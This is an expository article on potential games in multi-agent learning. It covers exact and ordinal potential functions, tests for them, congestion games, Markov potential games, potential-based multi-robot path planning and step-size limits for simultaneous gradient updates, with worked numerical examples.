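# Potential functions and cooperation in multi-agent learning: when selfish updates act like joint optimisation

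## What a shared potential function is

A potential function is a single function of the choices made by everyone in a group. When one member changes its choice and the others keep theirs, the function rises or falls by exactly as much as that member's cost. Game theorists, who study mathematically how people make decisions whose consequences depend on what others decide, call a group with such a function a potential game. The standard examples are commuters choosing roads and firms setting their output. Engineers now also apply the idea to learning programs, such as the controllers of self-driving cars.

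In multi-agent learning, several programs adjust their behaviour side by side, each for its own benefit. In many games, one agent's improvement prompts another to respond, which prompts further responses, and the process never settles. In a potential game, every selfish improvement also lowers a single function shared by the whole group, called the potential. The agents do not need to care about the group or know the function for this to happen. *Online Learning in Potential Games* (Barakat, 2025) therefore places potential games closer to optimisation than any other class of games. The function's lowest point is not necessarily a good outcome for the group.

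### Agents, costs and equilibrium

An agent is a decision-maker, such as a person, a firm or a program, with its own cost. Each agent i, numbered from 1 to n, chooses an action xᵢ. We write x₋ᵢ for the actions of all the others and x for the complete list. Agent i tries to minimise its cost Jᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ), which generally also depends on the others' actions. Much of the literature works with payoffs, utilities or rewards, which are the same quantity with the sign reversed. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) set out the basic form, in which each player has a finite set of strategies and every combination of strategies determines a payment to every player.

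In a unilateral change, agent i replaces xᵢ by some other action yᵢ while x₋ᵢ stays as it is. A best response is an action bᵢ that no such change can beat:

Jᵢ(bᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ Jᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for every action yᵢ.

It is the cheapest thing agent i can do, given what the others are doing. At a Nash equilibrium every agent is already playing a best response:

Jᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ Jᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every action yᵢ.

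No agent can lower its cost by moving alone. (In an approximate equilibrium an agent can still gain, but by no more than a small stated amount.) The condition covers solo moves only, and two agents who moved together might both do better. To judge outcomes for the group as a whole one needs a further quantity, the total cost

C(x) = J₁(x) + J₂(x) + … + Jₙ(x),

which treats a unit of cost as equally bad whoever bears it. That is a choice about what to count as good, and nothing in the definition of equilibrium depends on it.

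A function Φ of all the actions is an exact potential function if, for every agent i, every pair of actions xᵢ and yᵢ, and every x₋ᵢ,

Φ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − Φ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = Jᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

If an agent reduces its loss by 2 by changing only its own action, Φ also drops by 2. The same Φ must work for every agent, whatever actions the others have chosen. The formula uses only differences in Φ, so adding a constant to Φ doesn't affect whether it holds.

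There is an equivalent form which is often easier to use. If Φ and Jᵢ always change together when agent i moves, then the difference between them cannot depend on agent i's action. Hence

Jᵢ(x) = Φ(x) + dᵢ(x₋ᵢ),

where dᵢ is some function of the others' actions alone. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, writes payoffs in this way. Each agent's cost is a part common to everyone plus a part that the others determine and that the agent itself can do nothing about.

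Most games have no such function, and a separate test is needed to determine whether a given game does. Current research also relaxes the requirement to allow functions that match every unilateral change to within an error α, where α = 0 gives the exact definition. *Distributed Learning of α-Potential Functions in Strategic Multi-agent Systems* (2026) covers these functions and how agents might learn one when each has access only to its own payoffs.

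### Two agents choosing positions

Two agents each choose a position on a line. Agent 1 has its target at 0 and agent 2 at 3, and both pay for being apart. Their costs are

J₁ = x₁² + (x₁ − x₂)²,

J₂ = (x₂ − 3)² + (x₁ − x₂)².

The potential is

Φ = x₁² + (x₂ − 3)² + (x₁ − x₂)².

Φ is J₁ plus (x₂ − 3)². This extra term does not contain x₁, so when agent 1 moves, Φ and J₁ change by the same amount. Likewise, Φ is J₂ plus x₁², which agent 2 cannot affect. The penalty for being apart appears in both J₁ and J₂ but only once in Φ.

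Setting the derivative of J₁ with respect to x₁ to zero gives agent 1's best response, x₁ = x₂/2, which is halfway between its target and x₂. Similarly, agent 2's best response is x₂ = (3 + x₁)/2, halfway between its target and x₁. Suppose both agents start at their targets and take turns playing best responses, with agent 1 going first.

| Move | Positions (x₁, x₂) | J₁ | J₂ | Φ | Mover's saving |
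|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 3) | 9 | 9 | 9 | |
| Agent 1 | (1.5, 3) | 4.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Agent 2 | (1.5, 2.25) | 2.813 | 1.125 | 3.375 | 1.125 |
| Agent 1 | (1.125, 2.25) | 2.531 | 1.828 | 3.094 | 0.281 |
| Limit | (1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 3 | |

At each move, Φ falls by exactly the reduction in the moving agent's own cost, regardless of how the move affects the other agent. Agent 1's first move cuts agent 2's cost from 9 to 2.25, a larger reduction than agent 1's own, but Φ does not include this benefit to agent 2. Agent 1's second move raises agent 2's cost from 1.125 to about 1.83, and Φ still falls.

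Each move after the first shrinks the gap between Φ and 3 to a quarter of its previous size, so the positions approach (1, 2) but never reach it. That point is the only Nash equilibrium, because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 are the only values that satisfy both best-response formulas. It is also the minimum of Φ.

The example is a small case of the model of opinion formation in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren, 2012). Each person in a social network has a fixed inner opinion and an expressed opinion. A person's cost is the squared distance between the two, plus a weighted squared distance to each neighbour's expressed opinion. With two people, inner opinions of 0 and 3 and a weight of 1, these are the costs above. The best response is to express an average of one's own inner opinion and the neighbours' expressed opinions, so in this model people who seem to be swayed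 by their friends are each minimising a private cost. Bindel and colleagues found that repeated averaging converges to a unique Nash equilibrium. When influence between neighbours is mutual, this equilibrium minimises a function in which each disagreement counts once.

The method used to construct Φ is general. *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) splits a game into component games, one for each set of "active" players whose choices influence the payoffs in it. The game has a potential exactly when all the active players in each component have identical payoffs, and the potential is the sum of these shared payoffs across components. The position example fits this pattern because x₁² involves only agent 1, (x₂ − 3)² involves only agent 2, and (x₁ − x₂)² involves both and contributes equally to their objectives.

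Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, use this structure for cars that interact over many time steps. In their simulations, one car joins a highway from a ramp, with four cars ahead of it and four behind in the target lane. Each car's reward has its own terms for staying near 15 metres per second and avoiding hard acceleration, plus a penalty for getting dangerously close to each other car, which is identical for both cars in the pair. Yan and Liu prove that adding the cars' own terms to the pair terms, with each pair counted once, gives a potential for the cars' long-run rewards, provided that no car's actions alter how another car physically moves. Both cars in a pair must also put the same weight on their shared penalty, a condition that the theorem combining the two kinds of term doesn't state. In the experiments,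 a single network used by all nine cars is trained to increase the potential directly, so the training doesn't test nine separate selfish learners.

### Why one-at-a-time improvement must stop

A finite potential game has finitely many agents, each with finitely many actions. From any starting combination of actions, agents can change their actions one at a time, with each change lowering the cost of the agent that makes it, until no agent can improve. Each change lowers Φ by as much as it lowers that agent's cost, so no combination can occur twice. Because there are only finitely many combinations, the changes must end. They can end only at a combination where no agent can lower its own cost by changing its action alone, which is a Nash equilibrium.

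The proof holds whatever order the agents move in, and any strict improvement will do, even if it isn't the agent's best response. Agents must, however, move one at a time, and their cost functions must stay fixed. The proof gives only a weak bound on the number of moves, because the sequence visits each combination of actions at most once, but ten agents with four actions each have 1,048,576 combinations.

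Without a potential function, the conclusion can fail. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. The loser can always gain by switching, so players who improve one at a time cycle through the four combinations forever. Every finite potential game has a Nash equilibrium in which players choose without randomising. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) proves that almost no game in a class it calls harmonic games, which includes matching pennies, has such an equilibrium.

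A shorter argument also shows that an equilibrium exists. Let m be a combination at which Φ takes its lowest value. If an agent could lower its cost by a unilateral change from m, Φ would fall by the same amount, below its minimum, which is impossible. So every minimiser of Φ is a Nash equilibrium. This argument requires only that Φ has a minimum, not that the game is finite, so it covers the two agents on the line.

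A Nash equilibrium need not minimise Φ, however. The position example shows this if the agents may use only the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. From (0, 3), agent 1 can cut its cost from 9 to 5 by moving to either 1 or 2. If it moves to 1, agent 2 replies with 2, and the process ends at (1, 2), where Φ is 3. If it moves to 2, the process ends immediately at (2, 3), where Φ is 5. Agent 1's cost is then 5 and agent 2's is 1, and neither can move to a whole number that would make its cost strictly lower. The agents have therefore reached a Nash equilibrium with a higher Φ, even though agent 1's move was a best response. This happens only because positions are restricted to whole numbers, since on the full line (1, 2) is the only equilibrium. But many games of practical interest have several equilibria, and in those games the starting point and the order of moves determine which one the agents reach.

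### Where the idea came from

Potential functions entered game theory through the study of traffic. The section *Potential Games* in the *Handbook of Game Theory* dates their first appearance to the work of Beckmann and colleagues in 1956. In 1973 Robert Rosenthal described what are now called congestion games, in which each player picks some resources, such as the roads on a route, and the cost of each resource depends only on how many players use it.

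The potential of a congestion game is the sum, over all resources, of the delays users would face if they arrived one at a time. Suppose a road takes 1 minute for a lone driver, 2 minutes each for two drivers and 3 minutes each for three. With three drivers on it, the road contributes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to the potential. If one of them leaves, the sum loses its last term, 3, which was that driver's travel time. If the driver then joins another road, the sum for that road grows by the driver's new travel time. The potential therefore changes by the same amount as the driver's own travel time, which let Rosenthal conclude that such games always have a Nash equilibrium without randomisation.

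Economists developed a similar idea while studying oligopoly. A monopolist maximises profit, and a competitive industry behaves as if somebody were maximising social welfare, although every firm in it is selfish. In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) asked whether the few firms of an oligopoly also act as if an agent were maximising some "fictitious" objective function. The paper, which circulated as a working paper in 1989, derives necessary and sufficient conditions for the equilibria to look to an observer like solutions of a single optimisation problem. It also shows that equilibria that are not maxima of the function are unstable, apart from exceptional cases.

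Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named potential games and developed their general theory in a 1996 paper. They proved that every finite potential game is equivalent to a congestion game, so Rosenthal's class was much wider than it had seemed. They also considered firms that choose how much to produce at a constant cost per unit. If you multiply all the firms' outputs together, and then multiply by the margin between price and unit cost, the result rises whenever a firm makes a profitable change. The size of the rise need not match the firm's gain, so this function is weaker than an exact potential. It is neither any one firm's profit nor the industry's. Monderer and Shapley asked what the firms were jointly trying to maximise, and said they had no answer.

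### A common function, a common goal and a good result

A shared potential function only describes how the agents' costs change. Barakat says the players act as if they were in a hidden game with one payoff for all, and that they need not know about this game. This does not give them a common goal. In the position example, neither agent's cost is Φ, and agent 1 keeps improving its position at agent 2's expense.

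The prisoner's dilemma is a sharper example. Yildiz lists it among the games whose players have incentives as though they shared a payoff, despite considerable conflict. In Yildiz's version, converted into costs, two cooperators incur 1 each and two defectors incur 5 each, while a lone defector incurs 0 and the cooperator facing it incurs 6. Switching to defection lowers a player's cost by 1 whatever the other does, so the number of cooperators is an exact potential. Selfish moves reduce it from 2 to 0, where both players incur 5.

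Even a goal that really is common does not guarantee a good result. Barakat gives a game in which two players always receive the same payoff and there are two equilibria, worth 3 and 8 to each player. At the equilibrium worth 3, either player would lose by changing actions alone, so players who improve one at a time stay there. To reach 8, both would have to change their actions together.

The potential need not equal the total cost. At (1, 2) in the position example, Φ is 3 and the total cost is 4. The gap can be arbitrarily large. Adding 10x₂² to agent 1's cost changes no best response, because agent 1 does not control x₂ and agent 2 does not pay the added cost. Φ is still a potential and the agents still end up at (1, 2), but agent 1 now pays 42 there instead of 2. Candogan and colleagues call such terms the nonstrategic part of a game, and show that they do not change the equilibria but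 play a fundamental role in how efficient those equilibria are. They also show that changing only these terms can make a game's Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal outcomes, those in which no player can gain unless another loses.

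## Checking whether a group of agents has a potential function

Whether a group has a potential function depends only on the agents' cost functions, so anyone who knows those functions can check by calculation, without watching the agents play or learn. If each agent has finitely many actions, the calculation sums the changes in cost around a loop of moves, and if the costs are smooth, it compares derivatives. Engineers often need neither calculation, because they can write the costs in a form that guarantees a potential function.

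### Going round a loop of four moves

The check involves two agents, i and j, while the others keep their actions fixed. Agent i changes its action, then agent j does, then i changes back, then j changes back. If a potential exists, its four changes add up to zero because the group ends where it started. Each of those changes equals the change in the moving agent's own cost, so the four cost changes must also add up to zero. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse in 1996. If the sum is zero for every pair of agents, every pair of actions of each, and every fixed choice of actions by the others, the game has a potential.

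Suppose two drivers each choose between roads A and B. Road A takes 10 minutes for one car and 20 minutes each for two. Road B takes 15 minutes for one car and 18 minutes each for two, but driver 2 needs another 4 minutes to reach it. Both drivers start on A.

| Move | Mover's cost before | Mover's cost after | Change | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: both on A | | | | 0 |
| Driver 1 goes to B | 20 | 15 | −5 | −5 |
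| Driver 2 goes to B | 10 | 22 | +12 | 7 |
| Driver 1 returns to A | 18 | 10 | −8 | −1 |
| Driver 2 returns to A | 19 | 20 | +1 | 0 |

The changes sum to zero. With two drivers and two roads there is no other loop to check, so the game has a potential, and the last column gives its values. Sandholm describes building a potential by assigning any value to one combination of actions, then adding up the movers' cost changes along a path to each of the other combinations. The choice of path makes no difference. For example, if driver 2 had moved first, its cost would have gone from 20 to 19, and Φ would again be −1 with driver 1 on A and driver 2 on B.

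Matching pennies has no potential function. If the loser pays the winner 1, the loser can always cut their cost from 1 to −1 by switching. After four such switches, the coins are back where they started, and the movers' cost reductions add up to 8. A potential function would have to fall by 8 over those switches, but it must also return to its starting value because the coins do.

A single loop with a non-zero sum rules out an exact potential, but confirming one takes far more work because every loop must sum to zero. Two agents with 100 actions each have 24,502,500 loops to check. Sandholm reports a shortcut from unpublished work by Hino in 2009. If each agent's actions are numbered, it is enough to check loops in which both agents move between neighbouring numbers, because larger loops are made up of these small ones and the payoff changes along shared edges cancel. That leaves 9,801 checks.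 The number still grows rapidly as agents are added, and ten agents with four actions each need about 26.5 million checks even with the shortcut.

Many of those checks are redundant, but by Sandholm's count of dimensions, 6,815,745 of the equations for the ten-agent game are independent. Costs chosen without a potential in mind are very unlikely to satisfy them all, so in practice an exact potential comes from some regularity in how the costs arise. It is usually better to look for that regularity before checking loops.

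### Smooth costs

When each action is a number in an interval and the costs are twice differentiable, the loop can shrink to a tiny rectangle. Let agent i move by a small amount h and agent j by a small amount k, and then let both move back. To leading order, the movers' cost changes add up to

hk (∂²Jⱼ/∂xⱼ∂xᵢ − ∂²Jᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ).

The sum vanishes for every small rectangle only if

∂²Jᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = ∂²Jⱼ/∂xⱼ∂xᵢ

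for every pair of agents at every point. Monderer and Shapley showed that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. The left side measures how much a move by j shifts the slope of i's cost in i's own action, and the right side measures the reverse. Each agent must disturb the other's incentive by the same amount. If an action has several components, such as a position in space, the condition applies to every component of one agent's action paired with every component of the other's.

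In the example of two agents choosing positions, the slopes of the agents' costs in their own actions are

∂J₁/∂x₁ = 4x₁ − 2x₂,

∂J₂/∂x₂ = 4x₂ − 2x₁ − 6.

Differentiating the first with respect to x₂ gives −2, and differentiating the second with respect to x₁ also gives −2. The game passes. If agent 1 cared twice as much about the distance between them, its cross derivative would be −4 and the game would fail, although rescaling one agent's cost would repair it. (A potential that fits after such rescaling is a weighted potential.)

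The smooth counterpart of adding up cost changes along a path is a line integral. Starting from any reference point z and going straight to x,

Φ(x) = Φ(z) + ∫₀¹ Σᵢ (xᵢ − zᵢ) · (∂Jᵢ/∂xᵢ)(z + t(x − z)) dt.

For the position example, take z = (0, 0) and Φ(z) = 0. At the point (tx₁, tx₂) the integrand is

x₁(4tx₁ − 2tx₂) + x₂(4tx₂ − 2tx₁ − 6) = 4t(x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂²) − 6x₂,

and integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives

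Φ(x) = 2x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² − 6x₂.

Expanding x₁² + (x₂ − 3)² + (x₁ − x₂)², the potential found earlier by inspection, gives the same expression plus a constant, 9.

Some familiar models pass the derivative test for an exact potential only under narrow conditions. Yildiz applies the test to firms that choose quantities. If P(Q) is the price when total output is Q, and c is the cost per unit, firm i's profit is qᵢ(P(Q) − c). Its cross derivative with respect to firm j's output is P′(Q) + qᵢP″(Q), and firm j's has qⱼ in place of qᵢ. The two are equal at all outputs only if P″ is zero, so demand must be linear. Firms that set prices for slightly different products pass the test if demand is linear and the same price increase by either firm would send the same number of customers to the other.

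### Costs that pass without calculation

As noted earlier, a group of agents has an exact potential function if and only if each agent's cost is a common term plus a term that only the other agents can influence. The practical difficulty is recognising this form. Two special cases of it cover much of what engineers and economists build.

In one, agent i's cost consists of a private part and a part for each other agent:

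Jᵢ(x) = pᵢ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), where j runs over the other agents and cᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = cⱼᵢ(xⱼ, xᵢ).

Both members of a pair have the same pair cost. As in the position example, the potential is the sum of all private costs plus each pair cost counted once. The private costs can take any form. Pair costs can also differ between pairs, so two drones carrying glass can heavily penalise coming close to each other while each has a smaller penalty for coming close to a third drone, as long as the third drone has the same smaller penalty. A pedestrian and a lorry would probably not have equal pair costs, since a collision is much worse for the pedestrian.

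The other case is Rosenthal's congestion game. Let cᵣ(k) be the cost of resource r to each of its users when there are k of them, and let nᵣ be the number of users at x. Rosenthal's potential is

Φ(x) = Σᵣ [cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + … + cᵣ(nᵣ)].

When an agent moves from resource r to resource s, Φ changes by cₛ(nₛ + 1) − cᵣ(nᵣ), which is the change in the agent's own cost. If the agent changes its whole route, Φ rises by cₛ(nₛ + 1) for each road s it joins and falls by cᵣ(nᵣ) for each road r it leaves, so the total is again the change in the agent's cost. Roads on both routes don't affect the total.

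Each of four commuters can drive over a bridge, which takes 4 minutes times the number of cars on it, or along a ring road, which takes 9 minutes plus 1 minute for each car on it.

| Cars on the bridge | Minutes by bridge | Minutes by ring road | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 16 + 12 + 8 + 4 = 40 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 24 + 10 = 34 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 12 + 21 = 33 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 + 33 = 37 |
| 0 | – | 13 | 10 + 11 + 12 + 13 = 46 |

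If all four cars start on the bridge, the first to switch roads cuts its trip from 16 minutes to 10, and Φ falls by 6. The second cuts its trip from 12 minutes to 11, and Φ falls by 1. A third would lengthen its trip from 8 minutes to 12, so the process stops with two cars on each road, where Φ is lowest.

Drivers may also have fixed individual penalties for using particular roads. The earlier game with roads A and B is a congestion game with one such penalty, driver 2's extra 4 minutes. Adding that penalty to Rosenthal's formula gives the values in the game's table plus 30. The formula doesn't work when a user counts as more than one. If a lorry slows a road as much as three cars do, the sum depends on whether the lorry arrives first or last, so Φ is no longer well defined. Some routing games with vehicles of unequal weight have no equilibrium in which every driver sticks to a definite route,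 so they can't have a potential of any kind.

### Planning paths by solving one problem

The pairwise form has had its clearest practical use in robotics. Each vehicle's objective is to reach its own goal with little effort, and it is penalised for coming near another vehicle. An agent's action is a whole sequence of control inputs. Finding an equilibrium normally means solving one planning problem per vehicle, and these problems are coupled because each vehicle's best path depends on the paths of the others.

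Kavuncu, Yaraneri and Mehr (2021), in *Potential iLQR*, replaced these problems with a single one. They assumed that each vehicle's motion depends only on its own controls and that any two vehicles penalise closeness to each other equally. For three vehicles, their potential is the sum over time of three tracking costs, one for each vehicle, and three collision costs, one for each pair. Any plan that minimises it is a Nash equilibrium. The iterative linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method for planning a single robot's path, can do the minimising. It simulates the current plan, approximates the motion as linear and the cost as quadratic near that plan, solves the approximate problem, and repeats. Kavuncu and colleagues report that their planner outperformed the leading game solvers of the time in simulation. They also flew two quadcopters that swapped places and changed altitude to avoid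 each other.

Kavuncu and colleagues point out, however, that the game may have equilibria that don't minimise the potential. Two drones meeting head-on can pass on the left or on the right, and a planner that finds one of these solutions is useful only if the other drone follows the same one. This is easy to arrange when one computer plans for both drones, but much harder when the other drone runs someone else's software.

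Later planners moved more of the work to the individual agents. In *Distributed Potential iLQR*, Williams, Chen and Mehr (2023) have each robot minimise a smaller potential that covers only itself and the robots whose predicted paths come near its own. Each robot also computes controls for these neighbours, but carries out only its own. They tested the method on five small drones crossing paths, and report that earlier game solvers rarely handled more than three agents.

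Williams and Deshmukh (2024), in *Potential Games on Cubic Splines for Multi-Agent Motion Planning of Autonomous Agents*, described each path with fewer variables instead. Each aircraft chooses a few waypoints, and a smooth curve through them gives its position, velocity and acceleration. All aircraft then simultaneously take a small gradient step to reduce their own costs, share their new plans, and repeat. With private costs and symmetric pair costs, sufficiently small steps lower the potential, so this planner uses selfish updates rather than minimising Φ directly. In one simulated scenario, it took under 2 seconds to plan 400 seconds of flight for three electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, using curves of six segments. The planner finds a local equilibrium, where no aircraft can lower its own cost by slightly changing its path.

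Work since then has mostly tried to keep the potential while dropping unrealistic assumptions. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) handles vehicles that don't know each other's intentions by treating each possible intention as a separate player. It shows that the enlarged game can be turned into a potential game under further assumptions on the costs. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026) covers crowded spaces in which the paths open to one agent depend on where the others go.

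Qin, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization*, consider aircraft that may stray from their planned controls. Each aircraft plans as if an adversary could shift the other aircraft's paths towards it, within a fixed budget. The game still has a potential function if all aircraft have the same linear dynamics, the collision cost depends only on distance, and every aircraft gets the same budget. Equal budgets meet the symmetry requirement because the worst-case gap between two aircraft is then the same whichever of them is planning, so the collision cost is still the same for both. In simulations with up to eight agents, the method changed paths mainly where the risk of collision was high, and it added only modestly to the computing time.

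### When actions change the next state

Many learning agents face a situation that changes over time, partly because of what they do. The standard model is a Markov game. At each step, the group is in some state and every agent picks an action. Each agent then incurs a cost that depends on the state and all the actions, and the probabilities of the next state may depend on them too. An agent's policy πᵢ gives its probabilities of choosing each action in each state. Its long-run cost Vᵢ(s; π) is the expected sum of its costs starting from state s when the agents follow policies π, with the cost t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1.

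Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as one with a function Φ such that

Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every starting state s and all policies. This is the ordinary definition with policies in place of actions and long-run costs in place of immediate ones.

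Testing each state separately is not enough, because the whole game can lack a potential function even when every state has one. One of their examples has two agents, A and B, and two states. B loses 2 per step in state 0 and A loses 2 per step in state 1, while the other agent loses nothing. Neither agent can affect its own loss in the current step, so any constant is a potential function for each state taken alone. But the agents' actions determine the next state. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the group stays in its state if the picks match and switches if they differ. In state 0, A therefore wants to match and B wants to differ, as in matching pennies.

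The four-move test gives the same result when applied to policies. Let γ be ½, and suppose that both agents always pick 0 in state 1, so that the group never leaves it. If their picks in state 0 match, they stay there, and A's total cost is 0 while B's is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4. If the picks differ, B has a cost of 2 in the first step only, and A has a total cost of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 from the later steps. B can therefore lower its cost by 2 by switching its pick when the picks match, and A can do the same when they differ. Four such switches bring the policies back to the start, with a total reduction of 8. Leonardos and colleagues use a different argument. They prove that every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in policies without randomness, and this game has no such equilibrium.

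Terms that agent i can't influence are harmless within a single state, because agent i receives them whatever it does. But if agent i's actions affect how long the group stays in that state, they also affect how often agent i receives those terms. The group may then have no exact potential, even if the agents broadly want the same thing. In another example from the paper, the group stays in a state only if both agents choose a particular action, which they do with probabilities p and q. In the long-run payoff, the part that agent i can't influence within a single state is divided by 1 − γpq, which contains agent i's own probability.

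State-by-state testing can also reject a game that has a potential. Leonardos and colleagues describe a game in which the agents have directly opposed interests in one state, but in the next state each receives the payoff the other just got, scaled up to offset the discount. Both agents receive the same discounted total over the two steps, so their long-run payoffs don't conflict.

A potential in every state is enough if further conditions hold. The simplest such condition is that actions don't affect the next state, as when road conditions depend on the weather and not on the drivers. A more general condition is that an agent's own policy can't change the long-run total of the terms that the other agents determine. This holds if those terms equal one constant everywhere, and in particular if all agents always have the same cost.

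Another way to establish a potential function is through separate dynamics, where each agent has a local state, such as its position and speed, that only its own actions affect. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) notes that a potential at every step then implies one for the whole game. The potential at each step must match the change in an agent's cost when its local state and action change together, which is a stronger condition than matching it with the state held fixed. The rest of agent i's cost then depends only on the other agents' states and actions, which agent i cannot affect. The path planners and Yan and Liu's model of merging cars both rely on separate dynamics.

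Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also lists separable rewards combined with transitions that don't depend on the present state. This condition can't be sufficient as stated. Suppose we change the example of A and B so that the next state is 0 if their picks match and 1 if they differ. The transitions then ignore the present state and the rewards depend only on it, but the agents still play matching pennies over the next state. The combined effect of an action on present and future costs must also have a potential.

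These conditions may not apply widely in practice. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) calls the potential assumption rigid unless agents have identical interests. Liu, Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Markov Population Potential Game*, consider the usual conditions too restrictive for transport, where vehicles affect one another's earnings and later locations. They study populations so large that a single vehicle has a negligible effect, and give a condition on rewards and another on transitions that together ensure a potential exists. They say the reward condition often holds in transport, but the transition condition generally doesn't. When only the reward condition holds, the same optimisation still leads to an approximate equilibrium, in which any two actions that vehicles actually use differ in long-run value by at most ε. A planner can use their bounds on ε to judge whether the approximation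 is good enough.

### When only the signs agree

A game that fails every test so far may still have an ordinal potential, a function that falls after a unilateral change exactly when the mover's cost falls, though not necessarily by the same amount. For example, the quantity-setting firms have an ordinal potential but no exact one when demand is curved. Monderer and Shapley's function, the product of all outputs and the profit margin, equals each firm's profit multiplied by the outputs of the other firms. As long as every firm produces something, the other firms' outputs are positive and outside the firm's control, so the function rises exactly when the firm's profit does.

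In finite games, one-at-a-time improvement must still end at a Nash equilibrium, because the earlier proof requires only a function that falls at every improvement. Even a generalised ordinal potential is enough. It must fall whenever the mover's cost falls, but it may also fall when the mover's cost doesn't. As a result, its low points can miss some equilibria. For example, if every agent's cost is constant, every combination is an equilibrium and any function is a generalised ordinal potential, so its low points don't show where the equilibria are.

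Testing becomes harder, since in a finite game one has to rule out every loop in which each move is a strict improvement, including loops longer than four moves. For smooth costs, *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games* (Ewerhart, 2017) reports that no complete derivative test was available, and its own conditions can exclude an ordinal potential but not establish one. If an ordinal potential exists, two agents' best responses can't slope in opposite directions at an equilibrium inside the range of permitted actions. Suppose agent 1 wants to be where agent 2 is, with cost (x₁ − x₂)², and agent 2 wants to be at the mirror image of agent 1, with cost (x₁ + x₂)². The equilibrium is at (0, 0), but on the square with corners at ±1, one agent can always lower its cost by 4 by crossing to the other side, so the two cycle forever. The same cycling occurs on any smaller square around the equilibrium.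 The paper also shows that, where the cross derivatives aren't zero, an ordinal potential requires positive weights that make them agree at the equilibrium, which is a severe restriction with three or more agents.

An ordinal potential also loses the sizes of the changes, which matters for agents that randomise or learn from averages. Ewerhart gives a game that can be written with costs J₁ = (x₁ + x₂)² and J₂ = (x₁ + x₂)⁶. Both agents want the sum of their actions to be near zero, so J₁ is an ordinal potential. If agent 1 plays 0 nine times out of ten and 3 otherwise, agent 2 can reduce its expected cost from 72.9 to 7.3 by moving from 0 to −1, because the sixth power gives so much weight to the rare large miss. But the same move raises the expected value of J₁ from 0.9 to 1.3. J₁ always changes in the same direction as the moving agent's cost when actions are definite, but it can change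 in the opposite direction in expectation when they are random. Exact and weighted potentials don't have this problem, because averaging keeps equal differences equal and proportional differences proportional.

In Markov games, Leonardos and colleagues avoid the difficulty by requiring from the outset that the signs agree for randomised policies. Even then, their result for agents that each follow the slope of their own long-run payoff is weaker with an ordinal potential than with an exact one. They claim convergence only in the limit, without the bound they give for exact potentials on the number of steps needed to come within a given distance of equilibrium.

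## Choosing update rules that lower the potential

When one agent lowers its own cost and the others don't change their behaviour, an exact potential falls by the same amount. But learning agents usually all update at once, each using costs it measured before the others changed. Whether the potential then falls depends on the update rule, and especially on the step size.

### One gradient step for the whole group

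If actions are numbers and costs are smooth, an agent can improve by gradient descent. It finds the slope of its own cost in its own action and moves a short way downhill. With step size η, the rule is

xᵢ ← xᵢ − η ∂Jᵢ/∂xᵢ.

In a game with an exact potential, Jᵢ(x) = Φ(x) + dᵢ(x₋ᵢ). The second term does not contain xᵢ, so its slope in xᵢ is zero, and

∂Jᵢ/∂xᵢ = ∂Φ/∂xᵢ for every agent i.

Together, the slopes on the right form the gradient of Φ, so if all agents step at the same time with the same η, the group moves from x to x − η∇Φ(x). A central computer minimising Φ by gradient descent would make the same move. If an agent's action has several components, the agent supplies a block of the gradient instead of a single entry.

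The identity also covers agents that randomise. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026) prove a version for congestion games in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*. The slope of the expected potential with respect to a driver's probability of using a road equals the driver's expected travel time on that road. A driver who knows the average travel time on each road therefore knows their part of the gradient.

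Gradient descent can overshoot, however. If the curvature of Φ is at most L in every direction, a joint step lowers Φ by at least

η(1 − ηL/2)|∇Φ|²,

which is positive whenever η is below 2/L and the agents are not already at a point where all slopes vanish. The agents may use different step sizes, as long as each is below 2/L. A weighted potential works in much the same way, because the weights act like unequal step sizes.

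### Steps that are safe alone and unsafe together

An agent that tunes its step size alone uses the curvature of its own cost with everyone else fixed. When all agents move at once, the curvature of Φ along their joint move limits how large their steps can be, and this curvature can be much larger than the one each agent measures.

In the example of two agents choosing positions, each agent's cost has curvature 4 in its own action, so an agent moving alone can use any step size below 2/4 = ½. The curvature of Φ is 2 when the agents move equally far in the same direction and 6 when they move equally far in opposite directions. The larger curvature sets the limit for the pair at 2/6 = ⅓. A step size of 0.4 is therefore small enough for one agent moving alone but too large for both moving at once.

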